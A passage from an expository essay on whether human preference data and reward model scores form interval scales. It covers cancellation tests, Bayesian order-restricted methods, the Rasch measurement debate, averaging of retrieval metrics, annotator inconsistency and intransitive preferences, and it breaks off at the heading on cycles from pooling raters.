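A perfectly additive table would have zero stress. The parole table's stress was 27.1%, and the program's designer had suggested, for a related technique, that 20% indicates a poor fit.

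Perline and colleagues also fitted the Rasch model, a model of mental tests in which the log-odds of passing an item equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a person competing against an item. For comparison, they analysed an intelligence test that 1,094 Danish army recruits had taken and that Georg Rasch had used to illustrate his model.

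| | Parole data | Recruits' test |
|---|---|---|
| Stress of the best rescaling | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Correlation with Rasch scores for people | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Correlation with Rasch scores for items | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Subtables that could test double cancellation | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Violations | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |

The correlations are high even in the parole data. They show that the best rescaling was close to the log-odds, so the logistic link was a good choice among additive models. This doesn't mean an additive model was right, because the correlations compare one additive fit with another, and both fits leave out whatever isn't additive in the table.

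The Rasch model's own tests gave conflicting results. Overall, the parole data fitted the model slightly better than chance should allow, and only one of the nine items fitted badly. But for six of the nine, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the item's easiness stayed the same from low-scoring to high-scoring groups. *Conjoint Analysis*, a 1983 comparison of methods for choosing between the forms x + y + z and x(y + z), also found that tests of the axioms and measures of fit often conflicted.

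Another check was whether people and items shared a common unit, as they should under conjoint measurement. If they do, the same multiplier should convert Rasch scores into the program's scores for both. The two multipliers were 0.93 and 0.92 for the recruits, but 0.86 and 0.72 for the prisoners.

### What a count leaves out

Perline and colleagues pointed out that they couldn't attach a significance level to a violation rate of 24%. The subtables overlap, so the results from different subtables aren't independent. Each cell of the parole table belongs to 588 of its 4,704 subtables, so one percentage distorted by chance can produce hundreds of violations.

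The rate also depends on how much data each cell contains. The recruits' test had more people, and Rasch averaged the items in groups of two or three, which reduces noise. The recruits' lower rate may therefore reflect steadier percentages as well as a more additive structure.

As a baseline, Perline and colleagues cited the loudness study by Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt, where the rates were between 0.2% and 2.6%. This baseline is too low, because Levelt and colleagues assumed most of their comparisons instead of collecting them.

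Another possible baseline is the rate at which random data would pass. Arbuckle and Larimer studied this in 1976 and McClelland in 1977. Random orders are very unlikely to pass once either factor has more than three levels. The nine responses in a 3 by 3 table can be ranked in 362,880 ways. Of these rankings, 1,512 (0.42%) satisfy single cancellation, and 1,296 (0.36%) satisfy double cancellation too. In a 4 by 4 table, fewer than one ranking in a million satisfies single cancellation.

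These tiny rates make the test look harder than it is, because nearly all the difficulty comes from single cancellation, which preference data may satisfy simply because raters like fewer errors and clearer writing. A fairer baseline starts with the 42 tables whose ranks already rise along every row and column. In 22 of them, the two premise inequalities of double cancellation run in the same direction, so the condition requires a particular conclusion. Six of those 22 tables (27%) violate it.

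The parole data's 24% is barely below this rate, while the recruits' 11% is well below it. The comparison is rough because subtables of a larger table don't behave like independent random tables, and the parole table also violated single cancellation in places. Still, it suggests that the order of the parole data gave little evidence of additivity beyond the order of its rows and columns.

Researchers can use simulation to estimate how many violations noise alone would produce. They fit an additive model, use its probabilities to simulate many datasets with as many judgements in each cell as the real data, and count the violations in each dataset. If the real data contain more violations than 95% of the simulated datasets, noise around that additive model is an unlikely explanation.

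### Estimating probabilities under order restrictions

Counting violations treats a reversal of 0.1 percentage points the same as a reversal of 20 points. Order-restricted inference accounts for the size of a reversal by comparing the data with probabilities that obey the required order. Suppose a condition requires one choice probability to be at least as high as another, but raters make the first choice 55 times in 100 and the second 65 times in 100. The closest probabilities that obey the condition are 60% for both. If both were 60%, a difference at least this large in the wrong direction would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence of a violation is weak.

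George Karabatsos applied this idea to whole tables in 2001. His Bayesian method, as Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016), in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*, describe it, gives zero prior probability to any table that breaks the required order. A computer then draws thousands of tables that obey it:

1. It starts with random probabilities that rise along every row and down every column.
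2. It picks a cell and draws a new value between the limits set by the neighbouring cells. If the neighbours are 40% on the left, 45% above, 80% on the right and 70% below, the new value must lie between 45% and 70%.
3. It keeps the new value if this makes the observed choices more likely. Otherwise it keeps the new value only some of the time, and less often the worse the fit.
4. It repeats this for every cell, many times over, and discards the early rounds because they depend on the starting values.

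The remaining draws give a range of plausible probabilities for each cell. If many observed percentages fall outside the middle 95% of their ranges, the required order doesn't fit the data. Researchers can also simulate new choices from the draws and check whether the real choices are further from the drawn probabilities than the simulated ones.

These steps test single cancellation. For double cancellation, the method adds limits from diagonal neighbours, but the rule that Heene and colleagues give is stricter than additivity. It requires every step between neighbouring columns to outweigh every step between neighbouring rows. If the steps in accuracy are worth 1 and 3 and both steps in clarity are worth 2, the table is additive but breaks the rule, because the second step in accuracy outweighs a step in clarity. A table that fails this version of the test may therefore still be additive.

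#### Whether the method can tell good data from bad

Heene and colleagues simulated a 30-item test taken by 250 or 500 people. In some datasets the answers depended on two abilities, which should make the order of the items differ between people. The test of single cancellation rejected all of these datasets, even when the two abilities were correlated at 0.8.

But it also rejected every dataset that the researchers generated from a Rasch model with one ability. With 250 people, only 17% of the observed percentages fell inside their 95% ranges, and with 500 people, only 7% did. Under a Rasch model, a more able group has a higher chance of passing every item, and an easier item is easier for every group. The true probabilities therefore satisfy single cancellation exactly, so these rejections were false alarms, and more data made them worse. Heene and colleagues attribute the result to the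 role of error in the Rasch model, but a test that always rejects can't distinguish additive data from other data.

Domingue (2014) improved the method in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal intervals. Heene and colleagues tried his version, which checks both single and double cancellation, on two of their simulated conditions. It found violations in 27% of checks on the Rasch data and 28% on data with two weakly correlated abilities. It compared only adjacent rows and columns, where true differences tend to be small and noise can easily hide them. Domingue told the researchers that randomly chosen subtables seemed more sensitive.

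A violation rate of 27% is hard to interpret without knowing what rate additive data would produce. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, a recent preprint, provides this comparison by simulating a distribution of violation rates for data that follow the Rasch model. With 250 people, Domingue's method had little power to detect the simulated departures from interval scaling. With 1,000 people, it worked quite consistently. Testing is therefore feasible with moderately large samples, but each person in these samples answered a whole set of items. A thousand people answering 30 items give 30,000 answers in a single complete table.

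A table can also pass every test of double cancellation without being additive, as the 4 by 4 table of ranks showed. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) introduced a single test for the whole series of cancellation conditions. There is no usable formula for how likely the data are under all of those conditions at once, so the test uses synthetic likelihood, which replaces the formula with simulation. The method generates many datasets from a candidate model, summarises each with a few statistics, and measures how typical the real data's statistics are among them.

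### Testing each person's pattern of answers

Another method uses the pattern of answers each person gives instead of choice probabilities. *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms* (Karabatsos, 2005) begins by listing the possible patterns. Double cancellation involves three comparisons, so there are eight patterns. Two of them violate it, one where both premises hold but the conclusion fails, and one where both premises fail but the conclusion holds.

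Let θ be the probability that a person gives one of the other six patterns. Before seeing any data, Karabatsos gives each pattern a weight of ½, which adds up to 3 for the patterns that satisfy the condition and 1 for those that violate it. If s of N people satisfy the condition, the distribution for θ becomes

Beta(3 + s, 1 + N − s).

If the condition held without exception, θ would be 1. Karabatsos tests thresholds from 0.5 to 0.999. For each one, he calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much the data raise or lower the odds that θ is above the threshold. He rejects a threshold if the data cut those odds to less than a tenth of what they were.

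He applied this to a memory experiment in which 109 people tried to recall the same words in four successive trials. The trials formed the rows of the table and the words formed the columns. Double cancellation held for 88 people, and triple cancellation held for 94. The highest thresholds that survived were 0.75 and 0.90. (The paper's text describes a real experiment, although its table captions call the data simulated.)

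These figures are slightly lower than we would expect by chance, so they don't support double or triple cancellation. Karabatsos scored each recall as 1 or 0, and counted a tie as meeting the requirement that one score be at least as high as another. If every recall were decided by a fair coin toss, about 89 of the 109 people would satisfy double cancellation and about 96 would satisfy triple cancellation.

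The same problem affects pairwise choices. Karabatsos also tested the quadruple condition on 14 cancer patients, who had said which symptom in each of several pairs they would rather learn about. Twelve patients satisfied the condition. But 12 of the 16 possible patterns of choices satisfy it, so if all the patients had chosen at random, there would be a 28% chance that at least 12 of them satisfied it. The condition also concerns choice probabilities, which can't be estimated from one answer per pair.

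More answers from each person make individual tests more informative. Junge and Reisenzein (2016) tested the quadruple condition on comparisons of how intense different emotions felt, using resampling to allow for error, and most participants passed. But for most participants, the scales built from these comparisons differed from their direct ratings of intensity by more than measurement error would explain. If preferences between responses behave similarly, a rater's comparisons could support an interval scale even though the same rater's grades on a seven-point scale do not.

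### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose a test depends on whether one pair's choice probability is higher than another's, and the true values are 60% and 65%. To detect the difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgements of each pair. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470. Filling a 3 by 3 table at this rate would take about 13,000 judgements on a single prompt. The 25,000 or so judgements that Whitfill and Slocum collected would fill fewer than two such tables, and a typical preference dataset has only one judgement per pair.

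Larger differences take far fewer judgements to detect. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 350 judgements per pair, and telling 60% from 80% takes about 80. Researchers could therefore choose responses that are further apart, but this also makes double cancellation easier to pass. If both premises hold by wide margins, additivity predicts an even wider margin for the conclusion, so only a large departure from additivity could reverse the conclusion.

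To show a violation, researchers must also establish the direction of three comparisons. In the response-by-response table that failed, these were 45% against 40%, 80% against 70%, and 55% against 65%. If the true order of the first pair were reversed, one premise would be false and there would be no violation. If each percentage came from 100 judgements, the first in that pair would exceed the second by at least five points about a quarter of the time even if their true probabilities were equal. The evidence against additivity is therefore only as strong as the evidence for the least certain comparison. If the true percentages in each comparison were 60% and 65%, researchers would need about 2,200 judgements for each percentage to have an 80% chance of establishing all three directions.

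The feature-by-feature design needs fewer judgements because raters compare the cells with each other directly. Researchers only have to show that one percentage differs from 50%, instead of estimating two percentages and comparing them. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 judgements, while telling 60% from 65% takes about 2,940 across the two pairs. These five-point differences don't represent the same strength of preference, but the feature-by-feature design needs so few judgements by comparison that it is a better starting point.

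Numbers this large would probably require many raters, and pooling raters with different values can create false violations. As a compromise, a hierarchical model estimates separate probabilities for each rater but pulls the less certain estimates towards those of other raters. This reduces noise without assuming that all raters agree.

### When a test finds no violation

With 100 judgements per cell, researchers couldn't reject additivity for the response-by-response table that failed cancellation, even if its percentages were the exact true probabilities. Most small studies of preference data would have the same problem. Failing to reject additivity is therefore weak support for it, especially if one factor dominates the other so strongly that the table could hardly have failed. Even when a table passes convincingly, the spacing of the scores can remain largely undetermined, as it did for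 the 3 by 3 table of products.

Researchers can make a pass more informative by deciding beforehand how large a departure from additivity would matter. For example, they might tolerate choice probabilities that differ by up to 3 percentage points from the nearest additive set, and claim approximate additivity only if the whole 95% interval for the largest departure lay below 3 points. A small study would have too wide an interval to support the claim, so having too little data would no longer make it easier to pass.

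Researchers should report the size of the departure in percentage points of choice probability, or in units of utility if they have measured utility. The share of cells outside their 95% ranges is a poor substitute because it depends on sample size. With enough judgements, even a departure of half a percentage point would put a cell outside its range.

#### Whether the departure changes the better policy

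A departure of a given size can leave one choice between policies unchanged but reverse another. In the earlier table of answers about a medicine, the rater's utility for each answer was its accuracy score multiplied by its clarity score. The least-squares additive approximation is in brackets.

| | Muddled | Clear | Very clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors | −1 (−2.67) | −2 (−2) | −3 (−1.33) |
| 2 errors | 1 (1.33) | 2 (2) | 3 (2.67) |
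| No errors | 2 (3.33) | 4 (4) | 6 (4.67) |

Suppose one policy always gives a very clear answer with two errors, and another always gives a muddled answer with no errors. The first has the higher utility, 3 against 2, but the second has the higher additive score, 3.33 against 2.67. If both policies gave only answers from the middle column, comparing them by additive score would work perfectly.

In general, the error in comparing two policies is

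Σ (π₁ − π₂) × (utility − additive score), summed over the answers,

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two policies give each answer. If no additive score is wrong by more than d, this error can't exceed 2d. A policy that leads by more than 2d on the additive scores is therefore also better by average utility. Here d is 1.67, so a lead of more than 3.33 would be safe, and the second policy's lead of 0.67 is not.

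Utilities estimated from real judgements would also contain sampling error. Researchers can resample the judgements many times, recalculate both the utilities and the additive scores, and report how often each policy wins under each. If the same policy nearly always wins under both, the departure from additivity doesn't matter for that decision. If the winner changes, new judgements are most useful for answers that one policy gives much more often than the other.

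## Whether fitting a probabilistic model amounts to measurement

Cancellation tests can take hundreds or thousands of judgements per pair. Psychologists who design mental tests usually fit a probabilistic model instead, and some believe that a good fit is evidence of an interval scale. If they are right, a reward model that predicts raters' choices well may not need a separate test of its scale. Psychologists have debated this claim for the Rasch model, but most of the debate also applies to the Bradley-Terry model.

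### Two models with one form

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, then

ln[P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)] = θ − δ.

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. We get the Bradley-Terry model by replacing the person with response A and the question with response B, and counting each choice of A over B as a correct answer.

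The Bradley-Terry model is slightly stricter than a model of a mental test. The test model gives one set of numbers to people and another to questions, but Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, which must describe both how often it beats others and how hard it is to beat.

Brogden argued that the Rasch model is, under certain assumptions, a special case of additive conjoint measurement. Ability and difficulty are the two factors, and the chance of a right answer is their joint effect. Later psychologists called the model a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, explain that the curves relating ability to success are parallel for all questions, so the model needs no interaction between person and question.

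In *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, Vessonen sets out the argument that model fit supports a claim of measurement. An attribute that meets the conditions of conjoint measurement has an interval scale, and an attribute with the structure described by the Rasch model meets those conditions. If test data fit the model, that is evidence that the attribute has this structure and therefore an interval scale. To check the fit, researchers can sort people into groups by estimated ability and compare each group's success on a question with the model's prediction.

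In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, written with Fisher, Linacre makes the stronger claim that Rasch measures have the practical status of physical measures because one more unit always adds the same amount. But the estimates add up because the formula adds them, so they would add up even if the model fitted the data badly.

### Whether probabilities are relations between things

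Conjoint measurement starts from observable relations, such as a rater finding one answer at least as good as another, whereas the Rasch model starts from probabilities. In 2008 the psychologist Andrew Kyngdon argued that the Rasch model therefore doesn't map a system of empirical relations onto numbers, and so isn't measurement in the representational sense.

Borsboom and Zand Scholten replied in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agreed that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint scale, but thought it could in principle. In their view, the answer depends on what counts as an empirical relation, which philosophers haven't settled.

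Borsboom and Mellenbergh had already accepted that nobody can observe the relations in question, because they hold between expected values, such as true choice probabilities. They concluded that conjoint measurement and probabilistic models have different aims. Conjoint measurement constructs a scale to represent observed relations, while researchers who use a model like Rasch's suppose that an attribute exists and use it to explain people's answers. They test this hypothesis by checking its predictions, as they would any hypothesis about something unobservable.

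Kyngdon's objection matters more for reward scores when raters compare each pair fewer times. If they compare each pair 1,000 times, and C beats B 88% of the time while B beats A 73% of the time, the order of those two probabilities is nearly as certain as a direct observation. In a typical preference dataset, each pair appears once and the only probabilities available are the reward model's own predictions, so the order of those predictions can't be independent evidence that the model has the right structure.

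### Whether a good fit tests for quantity

The psychologist Joel Michell has made the most persistent case against treating fit as measurement. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that mental testers assume abilities are quantities, with levels that add up and stand in ratios to one another, when abilities might only have an order. According to Michell, textbooks on models like Rasch's leave this assumption out, though they state others, such as the existence of a single underlying ability and the shape of the curve relating it to the chance of a correct answer. He says that when a model fails, researchers question the stated assumptions rather than this one.

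He also thinks that a good fit often results from selection. Test developers discard questions that fit badly, and with enough effort they could assemble questions to fit any model, including one that only ranks people. The same doubt would apply to a reward model if its developer dropped the comparisons it predicted badly and then cited its good fit to the rest.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. A test of fit checks the assumption of quantity together with the shape of the curve and the model's other assumptions, and researchers often reject models that fail. This answers the charge that nobody tests the assumption of quantity, but a joint test can miss a violation of one assumption. The parole data, for example, fitted the Rasch model well overall despite many violations of double cancellation.

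Michell identifies the comparisons that would provide better evidence. If C ranks above B and B above A, the ranking implies that C beats A more often than B beats A, but not that C beats B more often than B beats A, because the stronger response also faces the stronger opponent. Only comparisons of the second kind can distinguish a quantity from a mere order. An overall measure of fit mixes them with comparisons that the ranking alone would predict.

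Even these comparisons are a limited test of quantity because, as Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out, an ability could be a quantity without combining additively with difficulty. For example, highly intelligent people might look for a complicated answer to a simple question and get it wrong more often than others. That could violate the cancellation conditions even if intelligence is a quantity. Similarly, a violation in preference data would refute the Bradley-Terry model without showing that the value of responses has no interval scale.

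Michell considers passing such tests only second best, because the evidence still comes from people's errors. He wants a psychological theory that explains what makes one question require, say, twice as much ability as another. He quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who concedes that most psychological attributes have no natural unit but defends the Rasch scale because an interval of a given size always means the same thing for the likelihood of solving a question. The same defence applies to reward scores, since a two-point gap always means odds of 7.4 to 1. Michell answers that a scale's usefulness is no reason to believe that the attribute is a quantity. The Bradley-Terry formula also does not explain what makes one essay two points better than another.

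### The error paradox

Michell's most striking argument concerns what happens when people stop making mistakes. Suppose A, B and C have values of 0, 1 and 3, and raters choose between them with probability

P(X over Y) = σ((v(X) − v(Y)) / s),

where s is the size of their errors. The table shows how often we would expect raters to choose the worse response in 1,000 comparisons of each pair.

| Size of error (s) | A chosen over B | B chosen over C | A chosen over C |
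|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 119 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 119 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When s is 1, the log-odds put B 1 point above A and C 2 points above B. When s is 0.5, the gaps are 2 and 4, so the second is still twice the first. When s is 0.2, a researcher would probably see a few errors between A and B and none in the other pairs. The data would put B about 5 points above A but would set no upper limit on how far C is above B. With no errors, scores of 0, 1 and 3 fit the choices no better than 0, 1 and 1.73 or 0, 1 and 100.

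In a mental test, removing the errors gives a Guttman scale, on which a person answers a question correctly exactly when their ability is at least as high as its difficulty. Such answers only put people and questions in order. Michell finds this paradoxical because better observation usually makes measurement more precise, but here it eliminates the intervals. He imagines astronomers who think they can see planets around a star through a haze. If the planets vanished when the haze cleared, the astronomers would conclude that the haze had created them. Michell suspects that error similarly creates the intervals in mental tests.

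Psychologists disagree about whether the Rasch paradox is real. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, report that Sijtsma had denied the paradox and that Stephen Humphry had replied that it can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. They argue that the debate confuses the properties of a formal model, ideas about how people arrive at their answers, and the data they produce, and that the paradox disappears once these are separated. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that it is genuine. He adds that both Sijtsma and Humphry misunderstand conjoint measurement, which he thinks has a significant role alongside models like Rasch's.

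The table divides every difference in value by the same s, which guarantees that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B at every level of error above zero. With real raters, a constant ratio would be an empirical finding, and it would be odd if the errors had created the intervals. Researchers could test for it by comparing choices that raters make in a hurry with choices that they make carefully. If the ratio changed, the intervals would depend at least partly on the conditions of judgement. A stable ratio would count against Michell's suspicion but not refute it, because care might reduce the errors on every pair by the same proportion, including pairs that are unusually easy or hard to compare.

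Removing the errors, as in Michell's argument, also removes only one source of information about the intervals. Choices between gambles could still place B a third of the way from A to C for a rater who never makes a mistake, and trade-offs between accuracy and clarity can provide similar evidence. These intervals don't depend on error, so if a reward model's gaps matched them, it would be hard to dismiss the gaps as products of error.

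### Scales between ordinal and interval

Cristian Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* (2022) that researchers' knowledge of a scale usually falls between the two options the dispute has considered so far, an interval scale and a mere ranking. They may be unsure that the steps are equal but confident that no step is three times as large as another. This rules out some of the transformations that an ordinal scale allows, so more conclusions about averages are safe.

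With only a ranking, one policy has a higher average than another under every increasing transformation only if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality, and more likely to reach some. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose A, B and C are ranked from worst to best. A policy that gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time dominates one that gives them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. A policy that always gives B neither dominates nor is dominated by one that gives C a quarter of the time and A otherwise, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which has the higher average.

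Now suppose the developer doesn't know the true values but is confident that they rise with the reward score at a constant or slowing rate. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 3, always giving B is better than the mixture under every such curve. Its average on the original scores is 1, compared with 0.75 for the mixture, and flattening the top of the scale lowers only the mixture's average. This weaker condition is called second-order stochastic dominance. The developer needs a reason to assume that the scale flattens, such as the argument by Wang and colleagues that going from a 99% to a 99.9% win rate adds little value.

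*On Measurement Scales* also describes scales in terms of belief. On this view, an average of scores with uneven steps is evidence of uncertain reliability, and it should count for more when the steps are closer to equal. A researcher could treat it as worthless only if they were certain that the steps were wildly unequal, or knew so little that they couldn't rule out any degree of inequality. Few researchers are in either position. Even the Mohs scale, the standard example of an ordinal scale, may not be purely ordinal. Friedrich Mohs thought that its steps were fairly similar in size, except for the last one, and later research largely supported him.

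### Whether uneven scores can be averaged

Researchers who evaluate search engines have had a very similar argument. One of their measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so positions 1 to 4 score 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. They average these scores over many queries. Critics object that moving the first relevant result from position 1 to position 2 lowers the score by 0.5, as much as moving it from position 2 to infinity.

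*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) argues that several popular measures of information retrieval are not interval scales, so averaging them is improper. It proposes replacing each score with its rank among all possible scores, so that consecutive scores are equally spaced. On standard collections of queries, this changed an average of 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

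The change can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose one system always puts the first relevant result in position 2, and another puts it in position 1 for half of the queries and position 4 for the rest. The second has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.625 against 0.5. If positions 1 to 4 score 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5.

*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) defends the original scores with an example about salaries. Suppose a university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are only ordered, but the university can average the salaries because they are real amounts of money, even though the steps between them are uneven and nobody earns an average such as $925. By the same reasoning, if users valued search results in proportion to reciprocal rank, the average reciprocal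 rank would measure value to those users. Moffat requires that the numbers have an external justification and be chosen before anyone sees the results.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) reply in *Response to Moffat's Comment* that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense instead of its technical sense in measurement theory. They also insist that solvability requires an interval scale to have equally spaced steps. Solvability here means that if one gap is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller gap inside the larger one. A set of responses scoring only 0, 1 and 3 fails this condition because none scores 2.

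But solvability concerns all possible objects, and somebody could write a response that scores 2. It is also a condition for proving that a scale exists, and a particular set of readings needn't satisfy it. Temperatures of 0, 1 and 3 °C are on an interval scale even though they are unevenly spaced. Moffat is therefore right that unevenly spaced scores can have meaningful averages. Ferrante and colleagues are right that a sensible reason for choosing a measure may not justify its spacing. Their own remedy has the same weakness, because it assumes that neighbouring scores differ equally in usefulness, which doesn't follow from their order. The debate continued with *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023), another defence of reciprocal rank.

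Moffat points out that a $50 rise for a junior professor may bring as much satisfaction as a $100 rise for someone at the next rank. The average salary is still correct, but it doesn't measure average satisfaction. Likewise, the Bradley-Terry formula justifies using the spacing of reward scores to average log-odds, but not to average value.

### What good predictions show about a reward model

Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, responses A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 3, and the test set contains each pair equally often. A reward model with the right scores predicts 85.5% of the choices correctly. A model that gives the square roots of those scores is equally accurate, because both give the same response in each pair the higher score. Accuracy on held-out choices is therefore evidence only that the ranking is correct.

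The average loss on held-out choices is more informative. It is 0.379 for the right scores and 0.405 for the square-root scores, even when the square-root scores are multiplied by the best-fitting constant. On Vessonen's argument, a low loss is some evidence for an interval scale, especially if the predicted percentages are also accurate for separate groups of responses. Michell would want to know whether the model is right about the comparisons that a ranking doesn't settle. Answering Kyngdon's objection requires repeated judgements of the same pairs, so that the order of the choice probabilities doesn't come from the model.

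If the score is a hypothesis that explains raters' choices, as Borsboom and Mellenbergh propose, it should be tested against other explanations. One alternative is the kind of model that Nash learning uses, which takes both responses as input and predicts the choice without scoring either one. If it predicts held-out choices clearly better than a similarly trained reward model, single scores are missing something about the choices. If it does no better, the evidence for score differences is stronger than a low loss alone would provide.

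Some uses of reward model scores don't depend on whether fitting a probabilistic model amounts to measurement. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* points out that decisions based on mental tests are often binary or need only a coarse ordering, and best-of-n sampling likewise needs only a ranking. For training that maximises average reward, the size of a policy's lead would matter under Larroulet Philippi's approach. A developer could calculate how unequal the scale's steps would have to be to reverse the lead, then judge whether that much distortion is plausible.

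Even perfect predictions wouldn't establish that scores have the same unit across prompts, because they wouldn't show whether raters' errors are larger on some prompts than on others.

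## What is known about the structure of preference data

Checking whether people give consistent answers to the same question asked twice, or to several related questions, provides more direct evidence about a scale than a model's fit does. Researchers have run such checks on annotators' ratings of chatbot responses and on choices between gambles, but apparently no one has tested cancellation conditions on the data used to train reward models.

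### Whether annotators give the same answer twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, because the person had no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for something similar in two datasets of human ratings, both scored out of 100. In PRISM, people rate how much they like chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

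Some PRISM annotators scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the text gave people no basis for a stable preference. In another 14, two reasonable ways of judging the response conflicted. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

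The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. Of 683 near-identical pairs of prompts and responses, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, which is a better guide. The paper also gives a rate of 55% for about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Most of those pairs must contain different responses, since so few are near-identical, and scoring different responses differently isn't inconsistent.

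PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that made the same request in different words. Ratings by the same person were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. These percentages come from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged the wordings equivalent.

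Inconsistency doesn't by itself rule out an interval scale. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will sometimes contradict themselves, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But the same 75% could come from the wording of the question or the order of the responses, and the Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish these effects from a weak preference.

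#### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether consistent and inconsistent annotators give different ratings. They measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the variation in that person's ratings within a topic, such as privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half.

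These 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper presents them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves rated the same prompts, removing one of them would move the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

They also simulated small panels by drawing five annotators at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering annotators by consistency reversed this label for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. These 28 changes are 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported percentage may combine the two filters. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed about 11% of the labels.

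Another weakness of the measure is that an annotator who sees a large difference in harm between two privacy prompts will seem less consistent than one who rates them the same. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may be drawing finer distinctions, so their lower harm ratings aren't necessarily mistakes.

The same analysis is relevant to the equal-noise premise, that raters' errors are the same size on every prompt. Inconsistency varied more than four times as much between topics as between annotators (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), and annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained very little of it. If the measure reflects error, people make larger errors on some topics, which would compress reward scores on those topics. But a topic that covers a wider range of prompts would also have more varied ratings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

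Repeating questions can't reveal every problem. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative", while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both could pass every consistency test, although their answers measure different things.

### Cycles within one person's choices

Even people who answer consistently can have preferences that no scores represent. If someone reliably prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three responses can't be ranked, let alone placed on an interval scale.

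The best-known evidence for such cycles is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1 in 24. Some participants usually chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better chance between the two at opposite ends. Tversky had picked participants who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how often they do.

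In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that many of the results are consistent with transitive preferences that change from moment to moment. For example, a rater might rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B a third of the time each. This rater chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though the rater's ranking is transitive at every moment.

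Some cycles in a person's choices are too strong to come from switching between rankings. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if the person always chooses by some ranking, the rates of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. Rates of 80% each, which add up to 2.4, would show that the person sometimes has cyclic preferences.

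If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each, no reward scores can reproduce those rates. This is true whether the rater has cyclic preferences or keeps changing between rankings, although the difference matters for psychology.

There is little evidence from outside gambling. Karabatsos tested transitivity on the 14 cancer patients who had said which symptoms they would rather learn about. Twelve made transitive choices among three symptoms, but this could easily be due to chance, as could their results on the quadruple condition. Ordinary preference datasets provide even less evidence, because the same rater rarely compares all three pairs in a set of three responses.

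### Cycles from pooling raters

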